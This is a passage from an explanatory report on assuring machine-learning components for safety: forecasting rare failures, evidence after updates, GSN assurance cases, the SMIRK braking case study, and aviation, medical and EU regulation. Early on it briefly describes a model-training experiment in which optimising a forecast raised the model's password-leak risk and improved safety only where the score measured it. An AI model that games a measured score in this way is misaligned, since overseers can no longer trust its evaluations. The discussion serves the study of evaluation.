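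In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid in which about one layout in 700 was full of traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to do better at the task reduced it by a factor of 15. Also correcting each forecast using past errors raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. A 14-fold reduction in squared error means that the typical error fell by a factor of about 4.

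A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a risk score. Training can also make a model safer only where the score measures it. Their score covered only the first word of a reply, so they also generated 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

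This training worked because the researchers had examples of the rare attacks and layouts to train on. They tested the models only on new examples of the same kinds. The training can therefore prepare a model for rare inputs that developers can already sample, but it offers no protection against a kind that nobody has collected.

Better forecasting cannot remove that last limit. As with explanations, two bone-age networks that differ only on tagged X-rays look the same if no test image has a tag. Their test scores are identical, so any method that uses only those scores must give both the same forecast. If one X-ray in a million shows a tagged teenager's hand, a test of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain none, but in a billion uses the network that relies on the tag will make about 1,000 more mistakes than the other. To tell the networks apart, developers need information from outside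 the test, such as a table showing which hospital each training image came from.

### After an update

A clean test record applies only to the version that was tested. Developers who repair a fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure.

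The problem is more serious for learned components. A programmer who corrects one line can often show which functions use it, but retraining a network to cope with heavy rain can change millions of parameters, including some that affect how it performs in sunshine. Zhao and colleagues add that if a test car killed someone, the developers would have to change the design, which could make the earlier test data obsolete.

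Frequent updates leave little time for any version to build up a record. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developers release a new version every month and the assessor doesn't count miles driven by earlier ones, even a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 150 times that of human drivers.

Developers can quickly recover part of the old record by running the new version on stored test images, but only if they didn't use those images to guide the repair. They can't repeat test drives this way, because a recording shows what the cameras saw while the old version was driving. It stops being accurate once the new version brakes or steers differently.

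An assessor can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and so keep some credit for the old version's record. Suppose that record justifies 95 percent confidence in a claim, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the update made nothing worse. In the worst case, confidence in the new version is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. Without new tests, even an endless clean record for the old version couldn't raise that figure above 90 percent.

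The same argument applies when the conditions change rather than the model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has a clean record from autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The old record may not represent the new seasons, but an assessor may have good reasons to think they are no more dangerous. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine that belief with results from the new conditions, which reduces the new testing needed.

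Developers can also limit how much they rely on a new version at first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages, where safe driving in one stage supports moving to a larger one. Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a rough estimate of the risk in each stage. If a version has driven a million miles without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next stage is about 9 percent if that stage adds 100,000 miles and 91 percent if it adds ten million.

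## Building the assurance case

A decision to release a component may rest on test scores, proofs, explanations and miles driven without a failure. An assurance case sets out which claim each piece of evidence supports, and how the claims together justify the decision. People who did not build the component can then look for weak points in the argument.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete assurance case for the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, a car emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They also released the code, images and test results, so readers can check the argument against them.

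### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). These are its main elements, with examples from SMIRK:

| Element | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The model meets its safety requirements on the verification data |
| Strategy | How a claim breaks down into smaller ones | Argue separately about development and deployment |
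| Context | What the claim refers to | The description of the ODD |
| Assumption | Something the case takes as true | The hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements |
| Justification | Why a choice in the argument is reasonable | For a network this complex, testing is more mature than formal verification |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | The verification test results |

The diagram starts with one broad claim at the top. Strategies break it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

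Context matters because a claim such as "the component recognises pedestrians" could be true on an empty country road at noon and false in a city at night. The assumptions also matter, because the case contains no evidence for them.

An arrow from a test report to a claim shows only that the person who drew it thought the report was good enough. Paterson and colleagues suggest adding a separate confidence argument where readers might doubt that judgement, for example over whether the description of the operating environment is complete.

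### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the process behind the traffic-sign example, has six stages. Each comes with a GSN template that has blanks for the details of the component:

| Stage | Claim to support | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the larger system places on it, in the stated environment | Hazard workshop, system description, ODD |
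| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component, and the model meets them | Formal inspection of the requirements by reviewers from several organisations |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data-generation scripts, automated checks |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are suitable, and the model passes the developers' own tests | Development log, internal test results |
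| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Another team's test results |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the whole system | 76 simulated test scenarios, runtime monitor |

The templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

The fifth stage includes separate claims that the verification was independent of development and that the test data are sufficient, because one can be false while the other is true. An independent team may test only on images from clear summer days, or the developers may have already used an otherwise excellent set of foggy test images to tune the model. AMLAS calls for verification data with more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases.

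A formal proof similarly needs a supporting argument that the property captures the intent of the requirement and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its environment.

### What SMIRK has to do

SMIRK uses radar to look for objects ahead. When the radar data point to a collision within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. If the network finds a pedestrian, two checks can still prevent braking. An out-of-distribution monitor rejects objects that don't resemble the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

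The project team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The main requirements on the component are:

- It recognises pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy.
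- It misses pedestrians in at most 7 percent of images within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian at most once.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 93 percent figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked in simulation that the figure was adequate but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate, so meeting it is weaker evidence of safety than meeting a limit worked out from the hazard.

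### Eight pedestrians in 4,928 scenarios

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures. The team ran each one through the same 616 scenarios, which varied the figure's speed, direction and distance from the car, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios sent geometric shapes across the road, as examples of objects that should not trigger braking. Each figure and shape appeared in only one data set:

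| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The claim that the verification was independent is fairly strong. The network couldn't pass it by recognising figures from its training, and engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model led the work.

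The claim that the test data suffice is weaker. The 208,884 verification images show only three new people, in the same 616 scenarios as the training images. All the results for "males" come from the construction worker. The large number of images therefore gives little evidence about how well the network would recognise a fourth person.

The developers set the network's confidence threshold at 0.448, which kept false positives at 0.1 percent of their validation images. The rate was higher with new objects. Within 80 metres, it was 0.42 percent in the internal test, largely because the network mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians, and 0.21 percent in the verification. Adding the monitor eliminated all false detections of these shapes and cut the rates to 0.012 percent in the internal test and 0.015 percent in the verification.

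### The construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on images from the development data, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the error is above a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object and leaves the braking to the driver. These are the numbers of verification images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian:

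| Slice | Images | Missed without monitor | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Within 50 metres | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 metres | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Pedestrian at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Woman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the child's misses were at more than 80 metres, outside the required range. The more serious problem is that, with the monitor, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 2,600 images instead of 54, perhaps because his work clothes looked too different from the clothes in the training data. Borg and colleagues do not discuss this increase.

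All of the monitor's extra misses were within 50 metres. The child was visible in about 29,000 images at that range. The construction worker followed the same scenarios, so SMIRK probably missed him in nearly 9 percent of the images at that range. The limit is 7 percent, and the component must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The problem does not show in the average for all three people, which was 3.2 percent. The team considered the child the most troublesome slice and calculated a separate rate only for that slice, which was 0.81 percent.

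The monitor also caused SMIRK to break the requirement on consecutive images, which allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences. With the monitor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 percent of sequences. The results table gives the limit as 3 percent, so the requirement appears to be met, and Borg and colleagues report that the verification found no violations. An assessor could catch this discrepancy by comparing each limit in the results with the original requirement.

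The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, it slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99. The pedestrian had started 20 metres away, which left about a second, and full braking should have slowed the car much more in that time. Both runs met the requirement because it covered when braking starts, not whether the car stops in time.

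### What the restricted ODD leaves unsupported

SMIRK's ODD is a rural road in clear daytime weather with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. The case therefore does not support using SMIRK at night, in rain, when two people cross together, or when someone has fallen in the road. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

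The testing also has gaps inside the ODD. A real country road has signposts, deer and rubbish bags, but apart from moving clouds, the simulated one contains only scripted objects. The claim that SMIRK avoids ghost braking rests on tests with four geometric shapes. All the pedestrians shared one radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

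An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it couldn't tell the shapes from pedestrians, so the team made it examine only the area around each detected object. The final monitor may therefore be worse at detecting that the car has left its ODD. The team also turned it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

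### Explanations as evidence

SMIRK's assurance case contains no evidence from explanation methods. Such methods might have helped, for instance by showing which parts of the construction worker's image the monitor reconstructed badly.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case around explanations. The model in the paper predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but the patient risks complications such as pneumonia if they wait too long.

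The model is a neural network with 25 input features, trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. Its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. This gap is much wider than the one on Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, and Jia and colleagues use it to justify a model that people cannot interpret. A simpler neural network scored 0.784, below logistic regression, so complexity alone did not produce the improvement.

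The researchers used explanations for three purposes. The first was to decide whether to train on patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours. They suspected that these patients had come off the ventilator too early and would teach the network to predict readiness too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient whom only the first network wrongly predicted was ready. Using influence functions, they found that three of the 15 training examples most harmful to this prediction came from the suspect group, so they excluded the whole group. This evidence came from only one test patient.

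The second purpose was to check whether the network relied on medically sensible features. Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. The most important features, averaged over all patients, were sedation level, oxygen supply, ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity had little influence. Clinicians and published checklists supported this ranking.

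That agreement is reassuring, but it has another possible explanation. Doctors choose the ventilator mode and reduce sedation as they prepare to remove the tube, so the network may partly be detecting a decision they have already made, much as the Epic sepsis model picked up clinicians' suspicions. Averages can also hide a dangerous dependence that affects few patients.

The third purpose was to test robustness with counterfactuals. For one patient, the software found three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction, each involving at least five features. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness for that patient and noted that they would need to examine many more patients. A smaller set of changes might also reverse the prediction, and ruling that out would take a formal proof. All three sets included a successfully completed breathing trial and a different ventilator mode,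 and those two changes alone might have been enough.

Their GSN diagram puts these results under claims about model learning and clinical validation. For attributions and counterfactuals, it also includes a claim that the choice of method was reasonable, so a reader can challenge the method separately from the result. The claims about data quality and correct software still lack support. The top claim is that the model meets the requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", which doesn't specify how early or late a prediction may be.

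Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure an explanation's quality, and different evaluations favour different methods. Explanations also describe what a model does but not whether it is right to do it, so clinicians still have to judge that. They add that a system like theirs would often need clinical trials before use.

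Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a GSN template for the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its intended context. It has three branches:

- The method provides the right kind of information and is faithful to how the model works.
- The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
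- Its format is one that those people can understand.

They apply the template to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to make a diagnosis. Doctors normally work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and check the map against the scan. But this doesn't explain how either network produces its output, and the second could still rely on a quirk of the maps.

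Ward and Habli also warn that an explanation can satisfy its readers and still mislead them. A team that wants to use explanations as evidence that a model has no unknown shortcuts should therefore add a claim about how often its analysts find planted faults.

### How to write a claim about rare faults

No test of practical size can support the claim that a pedestrian detector has no dangerous faults. Developers can support a more limited claim, such as this invented one:

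1. In daylight, with visibility of at least 200 metres, the camera detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in the car's path. The evidence is 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, which by the $3/n$ rule gives 95 percent confidence.
2. A separate sensor measures visibility, and the car slows down when it falls below 200 metres.
3. A radar channel that works without the camera also brakes for large objects. It worked in all 300 simulated encounters in which the camera had missed the pedestrian.
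4. Only 100 cars will use the system until the developers and an assessor have reviewed its first six months.

The first part explicitly allows for a fault that affects 1 in 20,000 pedestrians, and the other parts limit the harm such a fault could do.

The second part is necessary because a restricted ODD protects people only if something keeps the car inside it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the ODD's limits for automated valet parking as quantities the car can measure, including light in lux and fog as metres of visibility. Its method also refines the limits automatically from simulation results, but experts need to check the refined limits. One learned rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h under certain conditions, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h under the same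 conditions if rain stays below a set limit.

A runtime monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss a design error. In the bone-age example, the training data contained many hands and hospital tags, so the monitor would probably not flag a tagged X-ray of a teenager's hand, and the network would still get it wrong.

The third part depends on whether the two channels fail together. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is

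$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{radar misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

Suppose the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the radar misses 1 percent of all pedestrians. If the failures are independent, both miss 1 in a million. But a small child half hidden by a parked car may be hard for both to detect. If the radar misses 20 percent of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the joint rate is 1 in 50,000, 20 times higher. The claim therefore cites the radar's record on 300 camera misses. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 successes show that the radar misses at most 1 percent of such cases, but only for the kinds of camera failure that the simulation produced.

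Two sensors do not always provide redundancy. SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object and the camera network also recognises a pedestrian. If each independently missed 1 percent of pedestrians, SMIRK would fail to brake for about 2 percent. A car that braked when either one detected a pedestrian would fail to brake for only 0.01 percent, but it would brake for false alarms from either one. SMIRK's monitor can only prevent braking, so it can't make up for missed pedestrians. The monitor also uses the same camera and training data as the network, so the same unfamiliar object could cause errors in both.

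The fourth part limits the number of people exposed. If each of the 100 cars meets ten pedestrians a day, the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, which is its limit, and the radar misses 1 percent of those, both would miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,000 days. With 100,000 cars, this would happen about once a day. The early cars also give the developers a real failure to study each time the radar detects a pedestrian that the camera missed.

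Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring checks whether the component still meets its requirements during operation, and can trigger a switch to another component or a safer mode. Offline monitoring checks for wider changes that might make the requirements out of date.

### Recording doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why part of an assurance case might be wrong. It can attack the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from one to the other. Teams that record defeaters in the case can show which ones they have answered and which remain open. These are some that an assessor could record for SMIRK:

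| Claim | Defeater | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance | The monitor rejects many images of the construction worker | Tests with many new figures in work clothes, after a repair |
| It meets the limit on consecutive misses | The results table uses a looser limit than the requirement | A justified change to the requirement, or a better monitor |
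| SMIRK avoids ghost braking | The tests used only four shapes | Tests with animals, signs and other roadside objects |
| The simulator represents a real car | The radar signatures are too simple | Recordings from a real radar |
| Braking starts early enough | The car hardly slowed in one collision | An examination of the braking record for that run |

The first defeater is a counterexample to its claim. The third is that the test results, even if correct, do not justify such a broad claim.

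Finding defeaters takes people who want the assurance argument to fail, and those who wrote it usually don't. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have also tried generating defeaters with language models.

Even a case without open defeaters leaves some doubt, and small doubts add up. If a top claim needs $n$ supporting claims to be true, and the assessor has confidence $c_i$ in each, then the confidence that all of them are true is at least

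$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-c_i)$$

If an argument depends on five claims, each held with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all five are true is at least 75 percent, because the doubts add up to at most 25 percent. If the doubts are independent, it is slightly higher, at $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent. With 20 claims at 99 percent each, the guaranteed minimum is 80 percent. Splitting an argument into more steps makes each step easier to check, but each claim then needs stronger support to maintain the same overall confidence.

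Most of these confidence figures are judgements, so the total is too. It is still useful for comparing weak points, because raising one claim from 80 to 95 percent helps far more than raising another from 98 to 99. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance go further and recalculate confidence while the car is driving. Their Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, combines current conditions such as fog with doubts about the data and the model. The result can only be as good as those probabilities, and it does not reflect conditions left out of the network.

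### Cases for language models and changing systems

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that traditional safety cases are based on the assumption that engineers specify what a system does and then build it. With a language model, developers discover many of its abilities after training, sometimes only when users try something new. Someone may therefore disprove a claim such as "the model cannot help with this kind of attack" by finding a better prompt.

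Second, developers who have no agreed right answers to test against may argue only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This claim is easier to test, but perhaps nobody ever showed that the old arrangement was safe.

A third change is that the owner of a system may not control the model inside it. If a hospital builds a tool on a company's language model, the company may update the model without notice, and the hospital's safety case then describes a version that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to current test and monitoring results, so that the case changes with the system. For this to work, someone has to decide in advance which results would make a claim fail and what to do if that happens.

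Yu and colleagues wrote two GSN templates for cars that take instructions in ordinary language. One is for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an instruction to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The other is for the claim that the car accepts safe instructions. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but be useless.

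They applied the templates to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, and divided the argument into nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. This gives the evidence a clear structure, but passengers can phrase a request to reverse in countless ways. To support the claim for even one situation, developers would need to test many wordings, including ones they did not write themselves.

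## How assessors and regulators judge the evidence

An assessor normally receives an assurance case after the developers have convinced themselves that the component is ready. The assessor did not watch the work and sees mainly what the developers chose to include. The most useful questions are therefore about how the developers produced the evidence, such as whether they tuned the model on the test data, which cannot be determined from a good test score alone.

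EASA (2026) advised aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask applicants for six things before discussing approval in detail: the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plans. The questions below follow roughly that order, because a bad answer to an early question can make later evidence worthless.

| Question | Failure of evidence it can expose | Answer that should stop approval |
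|---|---|---|
| 1. What must nobody use the component for, and what prevents it? | The tests cover one use and customers will have another | The limits exist only in the manual |
| 2. Who has seen the test data, and what did they change afterwards? | Developers tuned or chose the model on the test data | There is no record of access and no fresh data |
| 3. When did you fix the slices and limits? | The team chose them after seeing the results | There is no dated plan, or a planned slice is missing |
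| 4. Did you test the version you will install? | The results describe a different model | The versions differ and nobody repeated the tests |
| 5. Who chose the cases you explained? | The team shows only reassuring explanations | The developers won't explain cases that the assessor picks |
| 6. How many planted faults did your analysts find? | Nobody knows what a clean review is worth | There is no figure, and the case relies on explanations to rule out shortcuts |
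| 7. What happens when the component fails? | The tests were too few to rule out rare faults | The design assumes that it won't fail |

Developers can fix most of these problems, for example by collecting more test data if they have used theirs up. If they have no detection rate, the assessor can exclude the explanations and check whether the remaining evidence supports the claim.

Records of who used the test data may be incomplete, so it helps if the assessor collects a small test set of their own. Suppose the developers report a failure rate of 1 percent, and 500 new images produce 15 failures. At a true rate of 1 percent, that many failures would occur less than once in 4,000 such tests. The developers' test data may have influenced the model, or the new images may be harder. Either way, the reported rate does not hold for the conditions the assessor sampled. A set this small can easily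 miss a smaller discrepancy, though. If the true rate were 2 percent, there would be only about a 54 percent chance of seeing the ten or more failures needed to reject the 1 percent figure at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Developers may add a slice late, and if they notice in the results that a detector fails on wet roads, they should report it. The danger is that they quietly drop a planned slice or merge it with an easier one. An assessor can catch this by comparing the dated plan with the results line by line.

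The safest way to assess explanations is for the developers to fix the method and its settings before the assessor chooses the cases. When developers base a decision on one explained prediction, as Jia and colleagues did when they excluded a group of patients, the assessor should ask to see the same analysis for other cases.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has specified the evidence a learned component needs in more detail than most industries. For conventional software, engineers show that they developed each part from its requirements in a controlled way. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) adds "learning assurance" for parts that learn from data, meaning all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements, perform well enough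 on operational data it has never seen, and be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

These are objectives, and applicants have to find their own ways to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods to use. Two applicants could therefore offer very different evidence for the same objective, and EASA would have to judge each on its merits.

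The concept paper separates explanations for pilots and controllers, who need them in time to act, from explanations for developers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need much more detail. For the second group, EASA lists several purposes, including:

- establishing causal relationships between the model's inputs and outputs
- revealing undesirable bias in the data or the model
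- finding errors, or parts of the input range where the model performs poorly.

The paper also lists the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges for machine learning. Explanations can contribute to all of this, but EASA's definition of explainability requires the information to be "reliable", which is hard to show. An applicant who offers heatmaps as evidence that no bias remains should say which kinds of bias the heatmaps can detect, since the bone-age heatmaps highlighted the tag but not the blur. EASA puts this type of explainability under the same heading as learning assurance, so assessors can read the explanations together with the data checks and tests.

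EASA also limits where applicants can use machine learning. Aviation engineers give each part of an aircraft system a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept no components trained on labelled data at levels A or B, and it will accept those trained without labels only at level D. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes assign lower levels to parts that back each other up. EASA rules this out for the parts inside a learned component, which is sensible because separately trained models can share failures.

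Developers also increasingly use AI to produce the evidence. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified through a process that matches the risk. By that principle, a language model that reads 10,000 heatmaps and reports no shortcuts would need qualification, and testing it with planted faults would be an obvious part of that process.

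EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. It also reported that EASA had not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In the meantime, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to individual certification projects. A proposed third issue of the paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

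The industry standard that should supply some of the methods is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on it, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to the slides in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee was then aiming for publication in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

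The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled data and do not change in operation. Its upper limit for aircraft is level C, the same as EASA's. But for air traffic systems on the ground, the draft includes levels that the concept paper's second issue excludes, so EASA might not yet accept a system at those levels even if its supplier follows the draft standard.

SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. By that standard, a detector that misses 1 percent of signs is "correct" if its requirement allows 1 percent. The origin of each threshold is therefore very important. An assessor of SMIRK, for example, would need to ask where the 93 percent accuracy threshold came from as well as whether SMIRK reached it.

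### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Carmakers have two main documents. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera system does not recognise an unusual vehicle. Manufacturers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and covers requirements, data, testing and the assurance argument. Manufacturers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so an assessor needs to examine the criteria as well as the results.

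The US medical device regulator, the FDA, covers several of the assessor's questions in its 2025 draft guidance. Manufacturers should show that their test data are independent of the training data and report results for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals. The FDA also accepts plans that describe future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is practical for models that need frequent updates, but it relies on tests designed before the updated model existed. An assessor should check that the manufacturer tests each update on fresh data.

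England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They require a log of hazards, a safety case and monitoring after release. According to Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, neither standard defines what evidence of interpretability an AI system needs. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points:

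| Stage | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Rankings of the features that matter most to the model |
| Verification | Explanations of single cases, checked against clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Heatmaps that clinicians find usable |
| Decision to release | A summary that links these findings to the remaining risks |
| Monitoring after release | Checks on whether the explanations change over time |

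An advantage of this proposal is that safety officers would need no new documents. Monitoring explanations is also a good idea, since a model may start to rely on different features before its accuracy visibly drops. But Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated sepsis warning system, which cannot show whether the scheme would find real errors. The listed evidence also includes no detection rate. A safety officer could fill in every stage with explanations that look sensible and still miss a shortcut.

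The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems in many fields. Test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the people who use a system must be able to interpret its output. The Act also requires risk management, human oversight and appropriate accuracy and robustness. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance, so an outside assessor might never ask how they chose the test data. The Act treats aviation differently. According to EASA, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is the agency's response to the Act's requirements.

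### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and overlook evidence against them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage it, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe. In her view, engineers do better when their task is to show how it could be unsafe.

The best-known evidence comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown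 for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

The Nimrod accident shows that a long clean record can make people less willing to look for a fault, and that writing a safety case does not correct this. One accident cannot show whether safety cases do worse than the alternatives. People who assume that an aircraft is safe could fill in a regulator's checklist just as carelessly.

SMIRK's assurance case shows how errors can remain even when a team publishes everything. The wrong limit for consecutive misses and the failure to discuss the construction worker could be ordinary mistakes, but both made the component look safer than it was. Mistakes that made it look less safe would probably have prompted someone to check the results.

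The usual reply to this criticism is independent review, which helps only if the reviewers examine the evidence carefully. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the manufacturer's reports without reading them properly. Reviewers also need access to more than the finished argument. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, assessed the written case without inspecting the models. EASA tells authorities to consider what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they should leave to a separate assessor.

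The other response is to record defeaters, or doubts about the argument, in the case itself. A long list of answered defeaters can mislead, though, if the authors chose only doubts they could answer. It is better for someone else to raise the doubts and get credit for finding a flaw.

Two reviewers who work separately can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in an assurance case, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that the ten flaws are about half of the total. With $a$ and $b$ flaws found by each reviewer and $m$ found by both, the estimate is

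$$\hat N = \frac{ab}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, which gives an estimate of about four still unfound. The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other reviewer found it. Both will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. An assessor could also plant a few errors in a copy of the case, such as a limit that differs from the requirement, and count how many the reviewers catch.

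### Where engineers think the evidence falls short

Improving review does not help where nobody knows how to produce the evidence. The National Academies' 2025 report ends with a research agenda, which shows where a committee of specialists thought the methods were too weak. It calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

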